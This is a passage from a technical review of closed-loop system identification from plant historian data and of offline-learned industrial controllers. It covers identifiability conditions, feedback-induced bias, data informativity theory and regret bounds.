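min(na − nx, nb − ny)

and almost any signal of that order is enough, apart from a few special combinations of frequencies.

The proof generalises the tank example. Write the controller as Y·u = −X·y, where X and Y are polynomials in the one-step delay with no common factor. Changing the plant's polynomials A and B by ΔA and ΔB leaves the log unchanged only if

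ΔA·Y + ΔB·X = 0

Since X and Y have no common factor, ΔA must be some polynomial T times X, and ΔB must be −T times Y. T must include at least one step of delay, because the valve cannot affect the temperature instantly. So ΔA has order at least nx + 1 and ΔB at least ny + 1. If the model has too few coefficients for either, the only solution is no change. With a proportional controller, X = k and Y = 1, which reproduces the rule of adding k·g to a and g to b.

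Söderström, Gustavsson and Ljung (1975), in *Identifiability conditions for linear systems operating in closed loop*, derived necessary and sufficient conditions for a single loop with linear, noise-free feedback and no external signal. More than thirty years later, Gevers, Bazanella and colleagues (2009), in *Identification and the Information Matrix*, were surprised to find many results on how much excitation is enough but none on the smallest amount that would do. Their theorem shows that the setpoint has to make up exactly for what the controller lacks in complexity. For plants with na = nb, it gives these requirements:

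| Plant order | Proportional controller | PI controller | PID controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | order 1 | none | none |
| 2 | order 2 | order 1 | none |
| 3 | order 3 | order 2 | order 1 |

A constant nonzero setpoint has order 1, but in practice the model also has an unknown offset, and the setpoint must move at least once to separate that offset from the valve's effect.

*Closed-loop identification of MIMO systems* (Bazanella, Gevers and Mišković, 2009) shows that identifying a plant with several interacting loops does not always require exciting every setpoint.

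The 2009 theorem also covers ARMAX models, in which the disturbance is a weighted sum of present and past shocks, except when a factor of the disturbance model cancels against the closed-loop dynamics. In *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems*, Hu, Zachariah and colleagues (2025) allow for such cancellations and for extra delay. In their sufficient condition, one sample of extra delay has the same effect as one more past error in the controller. Allowing for cancellations can make the condition harder to meet.

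The setpoint excitation required can increase sharply when the disturbance has its own dynamics. Shardt and Huang's *Minimal Required Excitation for Closed-Loop Identification* considers a first-order process under PI control, with a separate disturbance model that has nD coefficients in its denominator. The setpoint then needs excitation of order nD + 2 − nk, where nk is the delay in samples. With nD = 1 and no extra delay, the required order is 3, whereas the ARX model of a first-order plant needs no setpoint movement. Sampling faster increases nk and so reduces the required order, but only if the process has a delay.

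Identifying the plant therefore depends on choosing the right model order, and the analyst cannot confirm that choice from the log. Gustavsson and colleagues show that adding any multiple of the controller's equation to the plant's equation gives another plant with the same closed-loop data. If the extra terms make these alternative plants more complex than the assumed model allows, the estimate will look unique only because the analyst's choice of model excluded them in advance. In a simulation by Gevers and colleagues, a combination of controller and setpoint signal was sufficient for one model but became insufficient when they added coefficients to the model, even though the plant was the same.

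### Integral action in principle and in practice

The tank's incumbent has no integral action, but most real loops do. By the theorem, a PI controller is complex enough to identify a first-order tank at constant setpoint. Let the controller be u(t) = −y(t) − I(t), where I(t) is the sum of all errors so far divided by an integral time of 240 minutes. Then

y(t+1) = (a − b)·y(t) − b·I(t) + e(t)

The second coefficient is −b alone, so plant B no longer fits. In a long record, y and I are almost uncorrelated and have about the same variance. With independent disturbances, a year of data gives b with a standard error of 4%, easily small enough to tell whether opening the valve heats or cools the tank.

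This is an exception to the impossibility result, but a fragile one. All the information comes from slow changes in I, so it accumulates slowly. After 100 hours of data, or 25 time constants, the standard error of b is still 40%. Weak integral action makes the problem worse, because I hardly changes and the valve position again depends almost entirely on the temperature. With an integral time of 40 hours, the variance of I is only a tenth of the variance of y, and a month of data gives a standard error of 47%. Such a regression is poorly conditioned, meaning that it has a unique solution but small amounts of noise change that solution a lot.

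Shardt and Huang found errors of similar size when they simulated a heated tank with a time constant of 200 seconds and a delay of 30 seconds. They generated 100 records of 5,000 seconds, also 25 time constants, for each combination of sampling time and controller. With a constant setpoint, the estimated time constants had a standard deviation of about 90 seconds. A single setpoint step halfway through the record reduced this to about 5.5 seconds. The real difference was larger, because they discarded estimates above 400 seconds, which occurred only without the step. Without the step, the estimates were also accurate only at sampling times up to 30 seconds.

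Longer records would reduce these errors if the plant stayed the same and its disturbances were independent from minute to minute. But disturbances often last, which is why engineers use integral action. Suppose the feed turns cold for several days. The controller gradually opens the valve until the extra steam balances the cold feed and the temperature returns to its setpoint. The log then shows a large valve movement with little apparent effect on temperature.

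Least squares takes this as evidence that the valve is weak. Let D be the variance of the slow disturbance, measured as the valve movement needed to cancel it, and let W be the variance of I due to the minute-by-minute disturbances. The estimate of b then tends to

b · W/(W + D)

The estimate is half the true value if D equals W, and a tenth of it if D is nine times W. These errors do not shrink as the record gets longer.

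### When the valve moves because of the disturbance

Feedback makes the valve respond to disturbances, so valve moves and disturbances are correlated. An analysis that treats them as independent attributes the effects of the disturbances to the valve.

Long-run averages show the size of this bias without any dynamics. Opening the tank's valve one unit eventually raises the temperature by one degree, so slow changes satisfy y = u + d, where d is the slow disturbance in degrees. Suppose that operators sometimes add their own offset v to the controller's output, for reasons unrelated to the disturbance, so that u = v − k·y. If v has variance R and d has variance D, solving the two equations and regressing y on u gives a slope of

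(R − k·D) / (R + k²·D)

With the controller off (k = 0), the regression estimates the true slope of 1 correctly. If the operators' moves have ten times the variance of the disturbance, the estimated slope is 0.82 at a gain of 1, 0.57 at a gain of 2, 0.14 at a gain of 5 and zero at a gain of 10. The disturbance changes the temperature by d/(1 + k), so in this example the loops that reject the disturbance best produce the most misleading logs.

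If the operators never intervene, R is zero and the slope is −1/k, so the regression has recovered the inverse of the controller's own rule. Gustavsson and colleagues warn that correlation and spectral analysis, two standard ways of estimating a process's response, give the same result when applied directly to feedback data.

For linear models in general, the bias comes from the noise model, the part of the model that describes how each disturbance depends on earlier ones. Let H₀ be the true noise model and H the one the analyst uses. At each frequency, the bias pulls the estimated response away from the true one by

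(H₀ − H) · Φ_ue / Φ_u

where Φ_u is the power of the input and Φ_ue measures how closely the input follows the random shocks behind the disturbance. In open loop Φ_ue is zero, so a wrong noise model makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. Under feedback Φ_ue is not zero, and the bias disappears only if the noise model is right. The analyst usually has to estimate that noise model from the same log.

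Bias is more dangerous to an improvement bound than missing information. If the data cannot distinguish two plants, a valid method returns a bound too loose to guarantee any improvement. But if the noise model is wrong, the estimate converges to a wrong value while its error bars shrink as data accumulate, so the method can return a narrow bound that is false. In the example with a gain of 10, the valve appears to have no effect, so the analysis would approve a controller that leaves it alone. The whole disturbance would then reach the temperature, instead of one-eleventh of it.

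Control engineers have three main approaches to estimating a plant from feedback data. The direct approach uses the recorded inputs and outputs as if there were no feedback. It requires a good noise model but no knowledge of the controller. The indirect approach first estimates the whole closed loop and then uses the controller's settings to work back to the plant, so an unrecorded valve limit or retuning can spoil the result. The joint input-output approach treats the valve position and the temperature together as outputs of a system driven by noise and any external signal. In a two-stage version, Wang and colleagues estimate how the external signal moves the valve, simulate the valve moves that this signal alone would have caused, and relate the temperature to those simulated moves, which the disturbances have not affected.

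None of these approaches can replace missing variation. On the tank's log, the indirect approach would give a closed-loop coefficient of 0.99168, but that would not be enough to determine the plant. According to Gustavsson and colleagues, if the direct approach with maximum likelihood cannot identify the plant, no other method based on the same inputs and outputs will succeed. They add that estimates from closed-loop data are not necessarily less accurate and that the best possible experiment may even require feedback, so they do not regard feedback itself as the obstacle. Wang and colleagues cite two theoretical studies and an industrial case study that found very limited potential in routine operating data, because identification requires something to break the dependence between the input and the disturbance.

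## How much usable variation real historians contain

The heated tank's log is an extreme case because its setpoint never changes and its valve is always under automatic control. Real plants have setpoint changes, periods of manual control and start-ups. One of the few plant-wide estimates of how much of a historian's data these make up comes from a chemical plant owned by Perstorp.

### A search through 37 months of plant data

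Researchers searched the plant's database for stretches of data that an engineer could use to fit a model good enough to tune a PID controller. The database covered 195 control loops: 58 for flow, 54 for level, 50 for temperature, 26 for pressure and 7 for density. It held four samples a minute for 37 months, a total of almost 1.15 billion.

The search algorithm needs little knowledge of the plant. It rescales every signal to run from 0 to 1 and applies a chain of tests, starting with the cheapest:

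1. Input change. The loop must stay in one mode for long enough, and its input must move. In manual mode the input is the valve position, and in automatic mode it is the setpoint.
2. Output variance. The measurement must then vary by more than a threshold, for example with a standard deviation of 1% of its range.
3. Conditioning. The algorithm fits a linear model and rejects the interval if the regression is poorly conditioned.
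4. Granger causality. Past inputs must improve the prediction of the output beyond what past outputs achieve alone. The strength of this evidence also serves as a quality score for the interval.

In one temperature loop in manual mode, a small valve move started the search. An outside disturbance then moved the temperature enough to pass the variance and conditioning tests. The algorithm rejected the interval at the last test because the valve's movement had not helped predict the temperature.

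The search took less than three hours on a desktop computer and selected about 1.45% of the samples. That averages about 15 days per loop over three years, but many of the intervals came from flow loops, whose setpoints changed often. Most other closed-loop operation was at steady state and failed the first test.

Flow data are also the least useful for a process like the tank. Flows usually respond within seconds, and a flow loop often takes its setpoint from a slower temperature or level controller. Its setpoint changes then show how the flow responds to the valve, but for the temperature process they are feedback corrections, with all the problems described in the previous section.

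The database included periods in which Perstorp's control engineers had run step tests in manual mode. The algorithm found all of them, and the models fitted to its intervals closely matched those from the original experiments. This is good evidence that the search can identify informative data. Because the 1.45% includes these tests, the share from routine operation alone is smaller.

In another respect the figure may be too low, because the algorithm ignored every period in automatic mode with a constant setpoint. The researchers excluded these periods partly because feedback causes conditioning and bias problems, and partly because, in their experience, such data very rarely lead to useful models, even first-order ones.

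The figure also depends on four thresholds, nine other settings and the purpose of the search. The algorithm assumes linear behaviour and analyses one loop at a time. An interval that is good enough for tuning one PID loop may contain no information about how several loops interact, or about the conditions a new supervisory controller would create.

Shardt and Shah examined an earlier version of the algorithm in *Segmentation Methods for Model Identification from Historical Process Data*. They joined simulated records from four different processes and checked whether the algorithm found the joins. It found them when the input was a rapidly switching test signal, but it found too few segments with step changes and too many with random noise. Overall, it almost always divided the data into far more segments than there were true models. The number of intervals from such a search is therefore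 a poor guide to the number of separate experiments in the log.

### Data recorded at a constant setpoint

The pessimistic conclusion that Wang and colleagues repeat comes from three studies: theoretical work by Gustavsson and colleagues, a 1995 paper by MacGregor and Fogal on noise models and filtering, and an industrial case that Bartee and McFarlane presented in 1998.

In 2013 Shardt and Huang proposed a search method that also accepts periods with a constant setpoint, in which only disturbances move the process. It fits an ARX model and judges the quality of the data by their conditioning. As Shardt and Shah point out, data from such periods are plentiful in industry, but the method requires the engineer to know the process's order and time delay in advance. The Perstorp algorithm needs neither. Shardt and Huang's method can therefore use more of the historian, but its results are only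 as reliable as the assumed order and delay, which may be impossible to confirm from the log.

More complex controllers also leave more information in the data. *Model-Plant Mismatch Detection for Cross-directional Processes* considers paper machines under model predictive control, where rows of actuators adjust the sheet's properties across its width. Actuators that reach and leave their limits can make routine data from these machines informative, as valve limits can for the tank. The paper's estimates provably converge to the true model if the data are informative enough.

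Even so, it warns that estimates from routine data typically have a large variance, and its task is easier than certifying a controller. Its method fits many models to data from a period of good operation, measures how widely they scatter, and raises an alarm when later models fall outside that range. An engineer can use this to detect that a plant has changed without knowing exactly how the plant behaves. The evidence comes from simulated paper machines.

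### Coefficients with the wrong sign

A common sign of trouble in a model fitted to plant data is a coefficient that contradicts basic physics. Take a distillation column that must keep a heavy impurity out of its top product. Operators or a controller can return more of the condensed liquid to the column, a flow called reflux, which washes the impurity back down. Suppose that one more unit of reflux lowers the impurity by one unit:

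impurity = d − reflux

where d is the effect of a heavier feed and everything is a deviation from normal. The controller adds four units of reflux for each unit of impurity. Solving the two equations gives an impurity of d/5 and a reflux of 4d/5. In the log, high reflux always accompanies high impurity, and a regression concludes that each unit of reflux raises the impurity by a quarter of a unit.

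The regression has recovered the inverse of the controller's rule, as it did for the tank. *Model-Plant Mismatch Detection for Cross-directional Processes* notes that this often happens with flexible models when nothing outside the loop moves the process. One remedy is to build the known time delay into the model. The controller reacts to the impurity at once, but the reflux affects the impurity only later, so a model that uses only old enough reflux values is less likely to confuse the controller's reaction with the reflux's effect.

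The usual test on unseen data would not expose the error, because the reflux predicts the impurity perfectly in any data collected while the same controller runs the column. The wrong sign may be harmless in a soft sensor, a model that estimates a quality variable between laboratory samples. It is a serious problem when choosing control moves, because a candidate that cut the reflux by one unit would appear to lower the impurity by 0.25 but would actually raise it by 1.

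### Compression and other changes to stored values

Many historians have saved space by storing a new value only when it differs from the last stored one by more than a tolerance. Siang and colleagues report that many sites have switched this compression off as storage became cheaper, but the older years of a long record may still be compressed. The Perstorp study assumed uncompressed data.

Compression loses detail, and it can also make variables that move together seem to vary separately. If the tank's temperature has a standard deviation of one degree and the historian stores it with a tolerance of half a degree, the historian stores a new value about every 20 minutes, and an analyst fills the gaps by repeating the last one. But the controller acted on the live temperature, so if the valve position is uncompressed, it no longer equals the stored temperature with its sign reversed.

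Unlike a regression on the original data, a regression on this record has a unique solution, but that solution is wrong. When the valve has closed further than the stored temperature would explain, the true temperature has risen, and the next stored value will probably be higher. In the fitted model, closing the steam valve therefore heats the tank, with an effect roughly 50 times as large as the real one. An automatic search could misclassify this artefact as excitation.

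Filling the gaps with straight lines instead makes each filled-in value depend on the next stored point. A row time-stamped 10:05 may then contain information from 10:20, and a model trained on such rows can appear to predict the future.

Siang and colleagues add that a stored tag may not be a raw measurement, because the control system may have filtered or clipped it first. A laboratory value that changes weekly can also fill 168 identical hourly rows. They recommend checking the control logic and asking the plant's staff, because tag names can be misleading.

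### What operators know and the historian does not

Even in manual operation, which looks like the best source of excitation because no fixed formula links the valve to the temperature, operators move the valve for reasons the historian does not record. For example, a colleague may phone to say that a tank of wet feed is coming, or an operator may hear a pump labouring.

Suppose the tank again follows its long-run relation, y = u + d, where y is the temperature, u is the valve position and d is the slow disturbance. An operator learns of each disturbance in advance and cancels half of it, and also makes moves of the same typical size as these corrections for unrelated reasons. Half the variance of the valve position is then genuine excitation, yet the covariance between valve and temperature is zero because the corrections exactly hide the effect of the other moves. A regression would therefore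 estimate that the valve has no effect. Even if the unrelated moves had nine times the variance of the corrections, the estimated effect would be 0.8 degrees per unit, below the true value of 1.

The Granger test can also pass an interval wrongly when operators anticipate disturbances, because it detects only whether one variable helps to predict another. If an operator opens the steam valve ten minutes before cold feed arrives, the valve position becomes a good predictor of a fall in temperature, and the interval could pass even if the valve were disconnected.

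Some of the information missing from the historian may be in shift handover notes, alarm records and maintenance records, which Siang and colleagues suggest consulting. They also suggest watching how operators respond when a product fails its specification. Calculating an improvement bound would require this information in numerical form for the whole period the data cover.

The shift rota may offer a partial solution. If crews have different habits and the rota ignores the condition of the plant, the difference between crews is independent of the disturbances, even though the crews' individual moves are not. An engineer could then estimate the valve's effect by dividing the difference in average temperature between crews by the difference in their average valve position. The comparison fails if the crews also differ in something else that affects the temperature, or if the most experienced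 crew always takes the difficult days.

### Start-ups, grade changes and retuning

The richest variation comes when a plant leaves its steady state, either during a start-up from cold equipment to normal production or during a grade change from one product specification to another. *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection* (2026) notes that historians contain repeated transitions run by different operators or under different controller tunings. *HOFLON* was designed for such records.

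Repetition of this kind lets a learning method combine the good parts of different runs. One operator may heat the reactor well and another introduce the feed well, although nobody has done both on the same day. *Soft Sensors and Process Control using AI and Dynamic Simulation* (2022) describes offline learning as reconnecting fragments of recorded operations. In its simulated plant, a controller trained offline performed worse than one trained by interacting with the simulator.

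Transitions are rare, however, and each one counts as a single run in a statistical bound. Suppose a plant makes 30 grade changes a year, each scored between 0 and 1, and the scores have a standard deviation of 0.2. Even if the candidate were identical to the incumbent, so that every importance weight equalled 1, the strict bound of Thomas and colleagues would lie 0.40 below the average score after one year. Ten years of grade changes would reduce the margin to 0.06, provided the equipment, products and operators' habits stayed the same.

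Data from transitions such as start-ups contain little about steady production, because the plant passes through those conditions only briefly. A valve that strongly affects a half-empty column may have only a weak effect at full load. An engineer who used start-up data to certify a controller for normal production would therefore have to assume a known relationship between the plant's behavior during start-up and its behavior in normal production.

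Retuning gives a direct comparison of two controllers, but as in the tank example, the comparison helps only if the plant stayed the same. Engineers often retune a loop because the plant has changed, so a retuning done for an unrelated reason, such as a site-wide review, gives better evidence.

### Controllers learned from logs

A controller can perform well without a certificate, and several groups have tested controllers trained on conservative data. *NeoRL-2* (Gao, Tu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of seven simulated tasks, including a water pipeline, a nuclear fusion device and insulin dosing. To resemble industrial logs, each dataset comes from a deterministic policy, usually a mediocre one. The data for one task, which moves two masses connected by springs, come from a PID controller that ranked near the middle of those tried.

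On most tasks, the learned policies did not significantly outperform the policy that had produced the data. Gao and colleagues also warn that data from feedback controllers may teach a method incorrect relationships between actions and their results, a form of the distillation column's problem. Newer methods have made progress. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) reports the best result on four of the seven datasets and the highest total score, but this ranks it against other algorithms and does not show that it outperforms the policy that produced the data.

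The benchmark data also contain more usable variation than data from a plant at steady state. The pipeline's target flow changes at random about three times per run, which provides the outside excitation that the tank lacks. Runs of the spring task last at most 100 steps, so its 100,000 training samples contain at least 1,000 separate attempts to reach the target. Neither the benchmark nor its results include an improvement bound, since researchers can test each new policy directly in the simulators.

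In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Control of Complex Chemical Processes*, Park, Shim and Lee trained controllers on data from simulated chemical plants. These outperformed a model predictive controller whose model came from the same data. This is encouraging, but if the data were poor for identifying a model, the comparison was unfair to the model predictive controller. They say in the abstract that offline learning guarantees performance above some bound with high probability, but they don't give the bound's value there, so a reader can't tell from the abstract whether the guarantee is vacuous.

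Bloor and colleagues describe related work by Park and others on an industrial dividing-wall column, which separates three products in a single shell. The method learns first from historical data and then online, so its final performance cannot be credited to the historical data alone.

An oil refinery has used offline learning to automate pressure control in a crude distillation unit. The training data came from several operators controlling the unit manually. Their inconsistency was one of the reasons for automating the task, and it also gave the algorithm different actions to compare. The developers call the method safe because training does not interfere with the running unit. This is a real advantage, but it does not guarantee that the finished controller will perform well. Zhan, Xu and colleagues also used historical operating data for DeepThermal, a system that optimises combustion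 in thermal power units.

The most detailed plant results come from Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a controller for the fans and water valves that cool two server rooms in a commercial data centre in China. The logs covered 20 months for one room and 15 for the other, at five-minute intervals, and came mostly from conventional controllers. Some fan speeds had stayed almost constant for long periods.

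To make up for the narrow data, the researchers built physical knowledge into the model, including which cooling units affect which sensors, and penalised actions far from those in the log. The controller first ran four of the cooling units in each room, then six and finally all ten or eleven. Over more than 2,000 hours of operation, it reduced the ratio of cooling energy to server energy by 14% to 21% without exceeding the temperature limit.

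The largest savings, 20% and 21%, come from comparing autumn runs with conventional control in May, so seasonal differences may have contributed. But a separate comparison within autumn also showed a clear improvement while the cooling water temperature stayed stable. On a small test installation with a stricter temperature limit, two rival learning methods saved energy but let the air get too warm.

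This is strong evidence that a controller learned from narrow logs can improve on its predecessor. But Zhan and colleagues offered no statistical guarantee before deployment. They checked the candidates offline, inspected their proposed actions, then relied on the gradual rollout, so the evidence of improvement came from running the new controller. If the hours were independent, 2,000 hours without a violation would rule out, with 95% confidence, only violation rates above about one in 670 hours, or 13 a year.

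## What extra assumptions can buy without new tests

The data centre controller improved on its predecessor despite narrow logs, and its designers had built physical knowledge into the model. This suggests a serious objection to the pessimistic argument so far. An improvement bound only compares two controllers, so an engineer who already knows something about how such plants behave may not need a complete model or data on everything the candidate would do.

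For example, every first-order linear plant that fits the heated tank's log has a = 0.99168 + b, where b is the effect of the valve. Raising the gain from 1 to 2 changes the closed-loop coefficient from 0.99168 to 0.99168 − b. The temperature varies less when this coefficient is closer to zero, so the candidate does at least as well as the incumbent on every such plant with b between 0 and 1.98. The upper limit is nearly 500 times the true value of b, so knowing that b is positive, because steam heats water, is enough to certify the candidate with ζ = 0.

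This guarantee doesn't specify the size of the improvement, which could be close to zero if the valve is weak. It also assumes that only temperature matters. Suppose instead that the cost is the squared temperature error in degrees plus 0.05 times the squared valve movement. If the incumbent's temperature has a standard deviation of one degree, its average cost is 1.05. The candidate's average cost is 1.2 times its own temperature variance, so it improves on the incumbent only if it reduces that variance by at least 12.5%. That requires b to be at least 0.0012, or 29% of its true value. An engineer whose heat balance put b at 0.004, to within a factor of three, could still certify the candidate.

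### Why weights and counts cannot use this knowledge

An importance weight depends only on the probabilities of the logged actions, so it cannot reflect physical knowledge, such as the fact that steam heats water. A count covers a single state-action pair, so even ten thousand visits to one pair provide no information about its neighbour unless the engineer has declared that the two share probabilities.

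In a linear model, every row of the log is evidence about the same two coefficients, a and b. A minute of data recorded one degree above the setpoint therefore helps predict what happens three degrees below it, and small valve moves help predict the effect of large ones.

If the incumbent had added jitter to the valve position, independent of the temperature and as large as its own corrections, a year of data would give b with a standard error of about 4%. Linear regression could then show, with 95% confidence, that the candidate reduces the mean squared error by at least 31%. Importance weights for whole shifts would have infinite variance on the same log, and the count-based formula would still require 450,000 years of data for one state-action pair.

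This large saving depends entirely on assuming linearity. If the log contains only valve positions below 60%, a linear model will predict the response at 80% with narrow error bars, even if the extra steam lifts a relief valve.

### One controller for every plant that fits the data

van Waarde, Eising and colleagues (2019), in *Data informativity*, developed a general theory of what can be guaranteed without identifying the plant. They call data informative for a control objective if a single controller achieves that objective on every plant that fits the data. It must be a single controller because the data cannot show which of those plants is the real one.

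This requirement is strict. Suppose the log of a simple linear plant, x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t), contains one step, in which x starts at 0, the input is 1 and x becomes 1. This step implies that b = 1 but leaves a unknown. Each possible plant can be stabilised by some feedback gain, but no single gain stabilises both the plant with a = 1 and the plant with a = −1.

For larger plants, let x be a list of n state variables, u a list of m inputs, and A and B the matrices of coefficients in

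x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t)

Let X₋ be the table of logged states, U₋ the inputs applied in those states, and X₊ the states one step later. The data identify the plant if and only if X₋ and U₋ stacked together have rank n + m, meaning that none of the n state variables and m inputs is a linear combination of the others.

Stabilising the plant can require less. If the plant is linear, any weighted mixture of logged steps is also a possible step. The theory looks for weights, written X₋†, that mix the logged states into n new ones, each with one state variable equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. Applying the same weights to the inputs gives a feedback gain, and applying them to the next states gives the closed-loop behaviour:

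K = U₋·X₋†  and  A + B·K = X₊·X₋†

The second equation holds for every plant that fits the data. If X₊·X₋† is stable, meaning that deviations die out, then K stabilises all of those plants. Van Waarde and colleagues prove that only gains of this kind do.

In their example, a plant with two state variables is unstable without control because one of them grows by 50% at each step. Three state measurements and two inputs are enough to find a gain that stabilises every plant fitting the data, although infinitely many plants fit.

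But there is only one such gain, and it is the rule that the two logged inputs already followed. With a single valve, this is always true when the theory can certify a gain without identifying the plant. If the valve followed a fixed linear rule throughout the log, the theory can certify only that rule. If no such rule fits the valve's logged inputs and the states varied enough, the data are enough to identify the plant.

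With several valves, a guarantee can sometimes cover a controller that changes how only some of them are used. Suppose operators moved a tank's steam valve independently, while its cooling valve always followed a fixed rule. A new controller could use the steam valve differently and still come with a guarantee, provided it left the cooling rule alone. The engineer would not need to know how the cooling valve affects the tank.

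This is consistent with the earlier result that the sign of b is enough to certify the gain-2 candidate. The theory covers every linear plant, including those where steam cools the tank, while the earlier result relies on the engineer's knowledge of physics to rule those plants out.

The 2019 theory also assumes data without noise. *The informativity approach to data-driven analysis and control* (van Waarde, Eising and colleagues, 2023) extends several of that theory's results to noisy data, provided the engineer can specify a limit on the noise. Such a limit wouldn't help with the tank's log, because every plant that fits the log implies the same disturbances.

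### From stability to performance

Stability alone is a weak guarantee, since the tank's existing controller is already stable. Van Waarde and Mesbahi (2019), in *Data-driven parameterizations of suboptimal LQR and H2 controllers*, come closer to an improvement bound by looking for a controller whose cost stays below a chosen limit. The cost is the sum of squared state deviations and squared inputs. An engineer could set the limit to the existing controller's cost.

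They prove that this does not require identifying the plant either. It can take as few as n samples, whereas identification needs at least n + m. Lower cost ceilings are harder to meet, and every certified gain must again have the form U₋·X₋†. If a single valve followed a fixed linear rule throughout the log, the only gain of this form is the incumbent's, so no improvement over the incumbent can be certified.

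One version of their method allows for disturbances, but it needs a measurement of each one. They give the example of aircraft that measure gusts with lasers. A plant might record its feed temperature, but it would rarely record every disturbance.

Another solution is to supply part of the model. Lin and Huang (2026), in *Data-Driven Output Feedback based Analysis and Control for Unknown Discrete-Time Linear System*, show that if the engineer knows the input matrix B, the data need only contain enough variation in the states, and the inputs no longer have to vary independently. In the tank, knowing b would give a = 0.99168 + b, which completes the model. A 10% error in b in either direction would change the predicted reduction in mean squared error only slightly, from 33% to 31% or 35%.

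### Why the best controller needs more information

Finding the optimal controller usually requires identifying the plant. Van Waarde and colleagues prove this for the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), the controller that minimises the sum of squared deviations and weighted squared inputs. The only exception is a special case where the best policy is to leave the inputs at zero.

The tank shows why. Let R be the cost of a squared unit of valve movement, k the gain and f the closed-loop coefficient. If the temperature starts one degree off and no further disturbances arrive, the total future cost is

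P = (1 + R·k²) / (1 − f²)

All the plants that fit the log have the same f, so they also have the same P. Minimising the cost of the next valve move plus the future cost shows that a gain k is optimal only if

R·k = b·P·f

Everything in this equation except b is the same for all those plants, so the gain is optimal for only one value of b. With R = 0.33, a gain of 1 is optimal for the true tank. If the valve were half as strong, the log would be identical but the optimal gain would be 0.46. On plant B, where steam cools the tank, the optimal gain would be negative.

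### When ignorance about the plant is harmless

If f were zero, the equation would not determine b. In larger plants, part of the model can be irrelevant to the controller for a similar reason. *Controller Identifiability* (Liu, 2026) gives a precise condition for this. Suppose the optimal controller for a known nominal model is running. Some changes to the plant would leave the closed-loop behaviour unchanged, so no amount of data from that controller would reveal them. Controller identifiability holds if no small change of this kind would alter the optimal gain.

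In one of Liu's examples, a system has two parts. The first behaves like the tank but has an unknown coefficient a, which can be learned from the closed-loop data. The second has no memory, so its next value depends only on the latest input and noise. A nonzero input to this part adds cost with no later benefit, so the best input is always zero. The strength of that input's effect stays unknown, but the best controller doesn't depend on it.

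This exception rarely applies to process plants. Liu proves that if the matrix A is nonsingular, controller identifiability holds only when the optimal controller's own data identify the plant. A linear process sampled at regular intervals has a nonsingular A unless it contains a time delay, because the effect of its present state fades but never reaches zero. The tank has a = 0.99584 and fails the condition when both a and b are unknown.

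### The cost of learning while running

Liu's results concern a controller that keeps learning while it runs. They measure its performance by regret, the extra cost of not knowing the plant at the start:

regret(T) = expected cost of the learning controller over T steps − expected cost of the best controller that knows the plant

For the best possible learning method, in the worst case among plants close to the nominal model, Liu finds three kinds of growth:

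- If small changes to the plant do not affect the optimal gain to first order, regret stays bounded.
- If some changes affect the gain but controller identifiability holds, regret grows like log T.
- If controller identifiability fails, regret grows like √T.

A rough calculation explains the last two rates. When normal operation provides all the information needed to determine the controller's gain, the squared error in the gain after t steps is proportional to 1/t. The loss at each step is proportional to this squared error, so the total loss over T steps grows roughly as log T. When normal operation leaves out some of that information, the controller must depart from what seems best to obtain it. If these departures cause a total loss of C, the remaining squared error is proportional to 1/C and adds a loss of about T/C over the whole run. The sum C + T/C is smallest when C = √T, so the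 total loss grows roughly as √T.

Ziemann and Sandberg (2022), in *Regret Lower Bounds for Learning Linear Quadratic Gaussian Systems*, had already proved that regret must grow at least as fast as √T when data collected under the optimal controller don't reveal something that affects its gain. Their proof shows that a controller can learn about the unrevealed part only to the extent that it incurs regret. When A and B are both completely unknown and the controller measures the full state, almost every system has this problem. They contrast it with minimum-variance control, for which Gevers and Ljung found in 1986 that the optimal controller is also the best experiment.

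For a year of one-minute steps, √T is 725 and log T is 13. The losses also depend on unknown constants, so the ratio of these two numbers does not predict the ratio of the losses. Doubling the running time, however, would multiply √T by 1.4 and add only 0.7 to log T.

These rates give little reason for optimism about historian data. Liu's main result requires the plant to lie within a distance proportional to T^(−1/4) of a known model, so a run 16 times as long needs a starting model twice as accurate. The learning controller can also choose its own moves, while an engineer with historian data has only a fixed log. If the engineer picks a gain from that log and never revises it, any error in the gain adds regret at every step, so total regret grows in proportion to T.

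Even with a good nominal model, learning may achieve little. In the √T case, running the nominal model's optimal controller without learning gives regret of the same order as the best learning method. The controller's squared gain error is at most proportional to 1/√T, which adds up to at most order √T over the run.

### A learned controller with a penalty for uncertainty

Nonlinear plants need a more flexible structure than a matrix of coefficients. *HOFLON* uses a critic, a model that predicts the discounted return of taking one action and then following historical practice. At each step, the controller searches for the action with the highest predicted return after subtracting penalties for unfamiliar actions and abrupt moves.

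*Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection* tests a new version, HOFLON-sGP, in which the critic is a Gaussian process. It assumes that similar states and actions have similar returns, and a formula called the kernel sets how quickly that similarity in returns fades with distance. For each possible action, the model gives a predicted return μ and a standard deviation σ, which generally grows with distance from the data. The controller chooses the action that maximises μ − κσ, minus a small penalty for moving the inputs, so a larger κ makes it more cautious.

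The test plant is a simulated polymerisation reactor. The controller must bring the polymer concentration to 100 kg/m³ while holding the temperature at 350 K. It adjusts the initiator feed and the coolant temperature every 30 minutes for 100 hours. The data come from 100 start-ups under PI controllers with randomly chosen gains. In all of them the coolant stayed between 340.1 and 344.4 K, although the controller could set it anywhere from 280 to 400 K.

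With κ = 0, 13 of 15 runs failed. The controller typically raised the coolant to 400 K after about ten hours, and the reactor went into thermal runaway, reaching more than 550 K. Far from the data, a Gaussian process predicts a default value, which here was the average return in the training data, so a disastrous action could look as good as an average historical one.

With κ = 3, none of the 15 runs failed. Even the worst scored 13,398, compared with 12,327 for the best historical start-up, and the temperature never exceeded 355.7 K. However, the method had the advantage of a log from 100 differently tuned controllers, and 15 successes, even if independent, would rule out only failure rates above 18% with 95% confidence. The tests also varied the critic and the measurement noise but not the plant, and the researchers had chosen κ = 3 using the same noise sequences.

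### How much loss the controller's own bound permits

The paper also derives a bound relative to historical practice. Assume that the critic's error never exceeds κσ at the states the new controller visits, for either its own actions or historical ones. The chosen action is worth at least its cautious score, μ − κσ. Apart from the small movement penalty, that score is at least as high as the historical action's cautious score, which is at most 2κσ below the historical action's true value. Adding up this possible loss over a horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps gives

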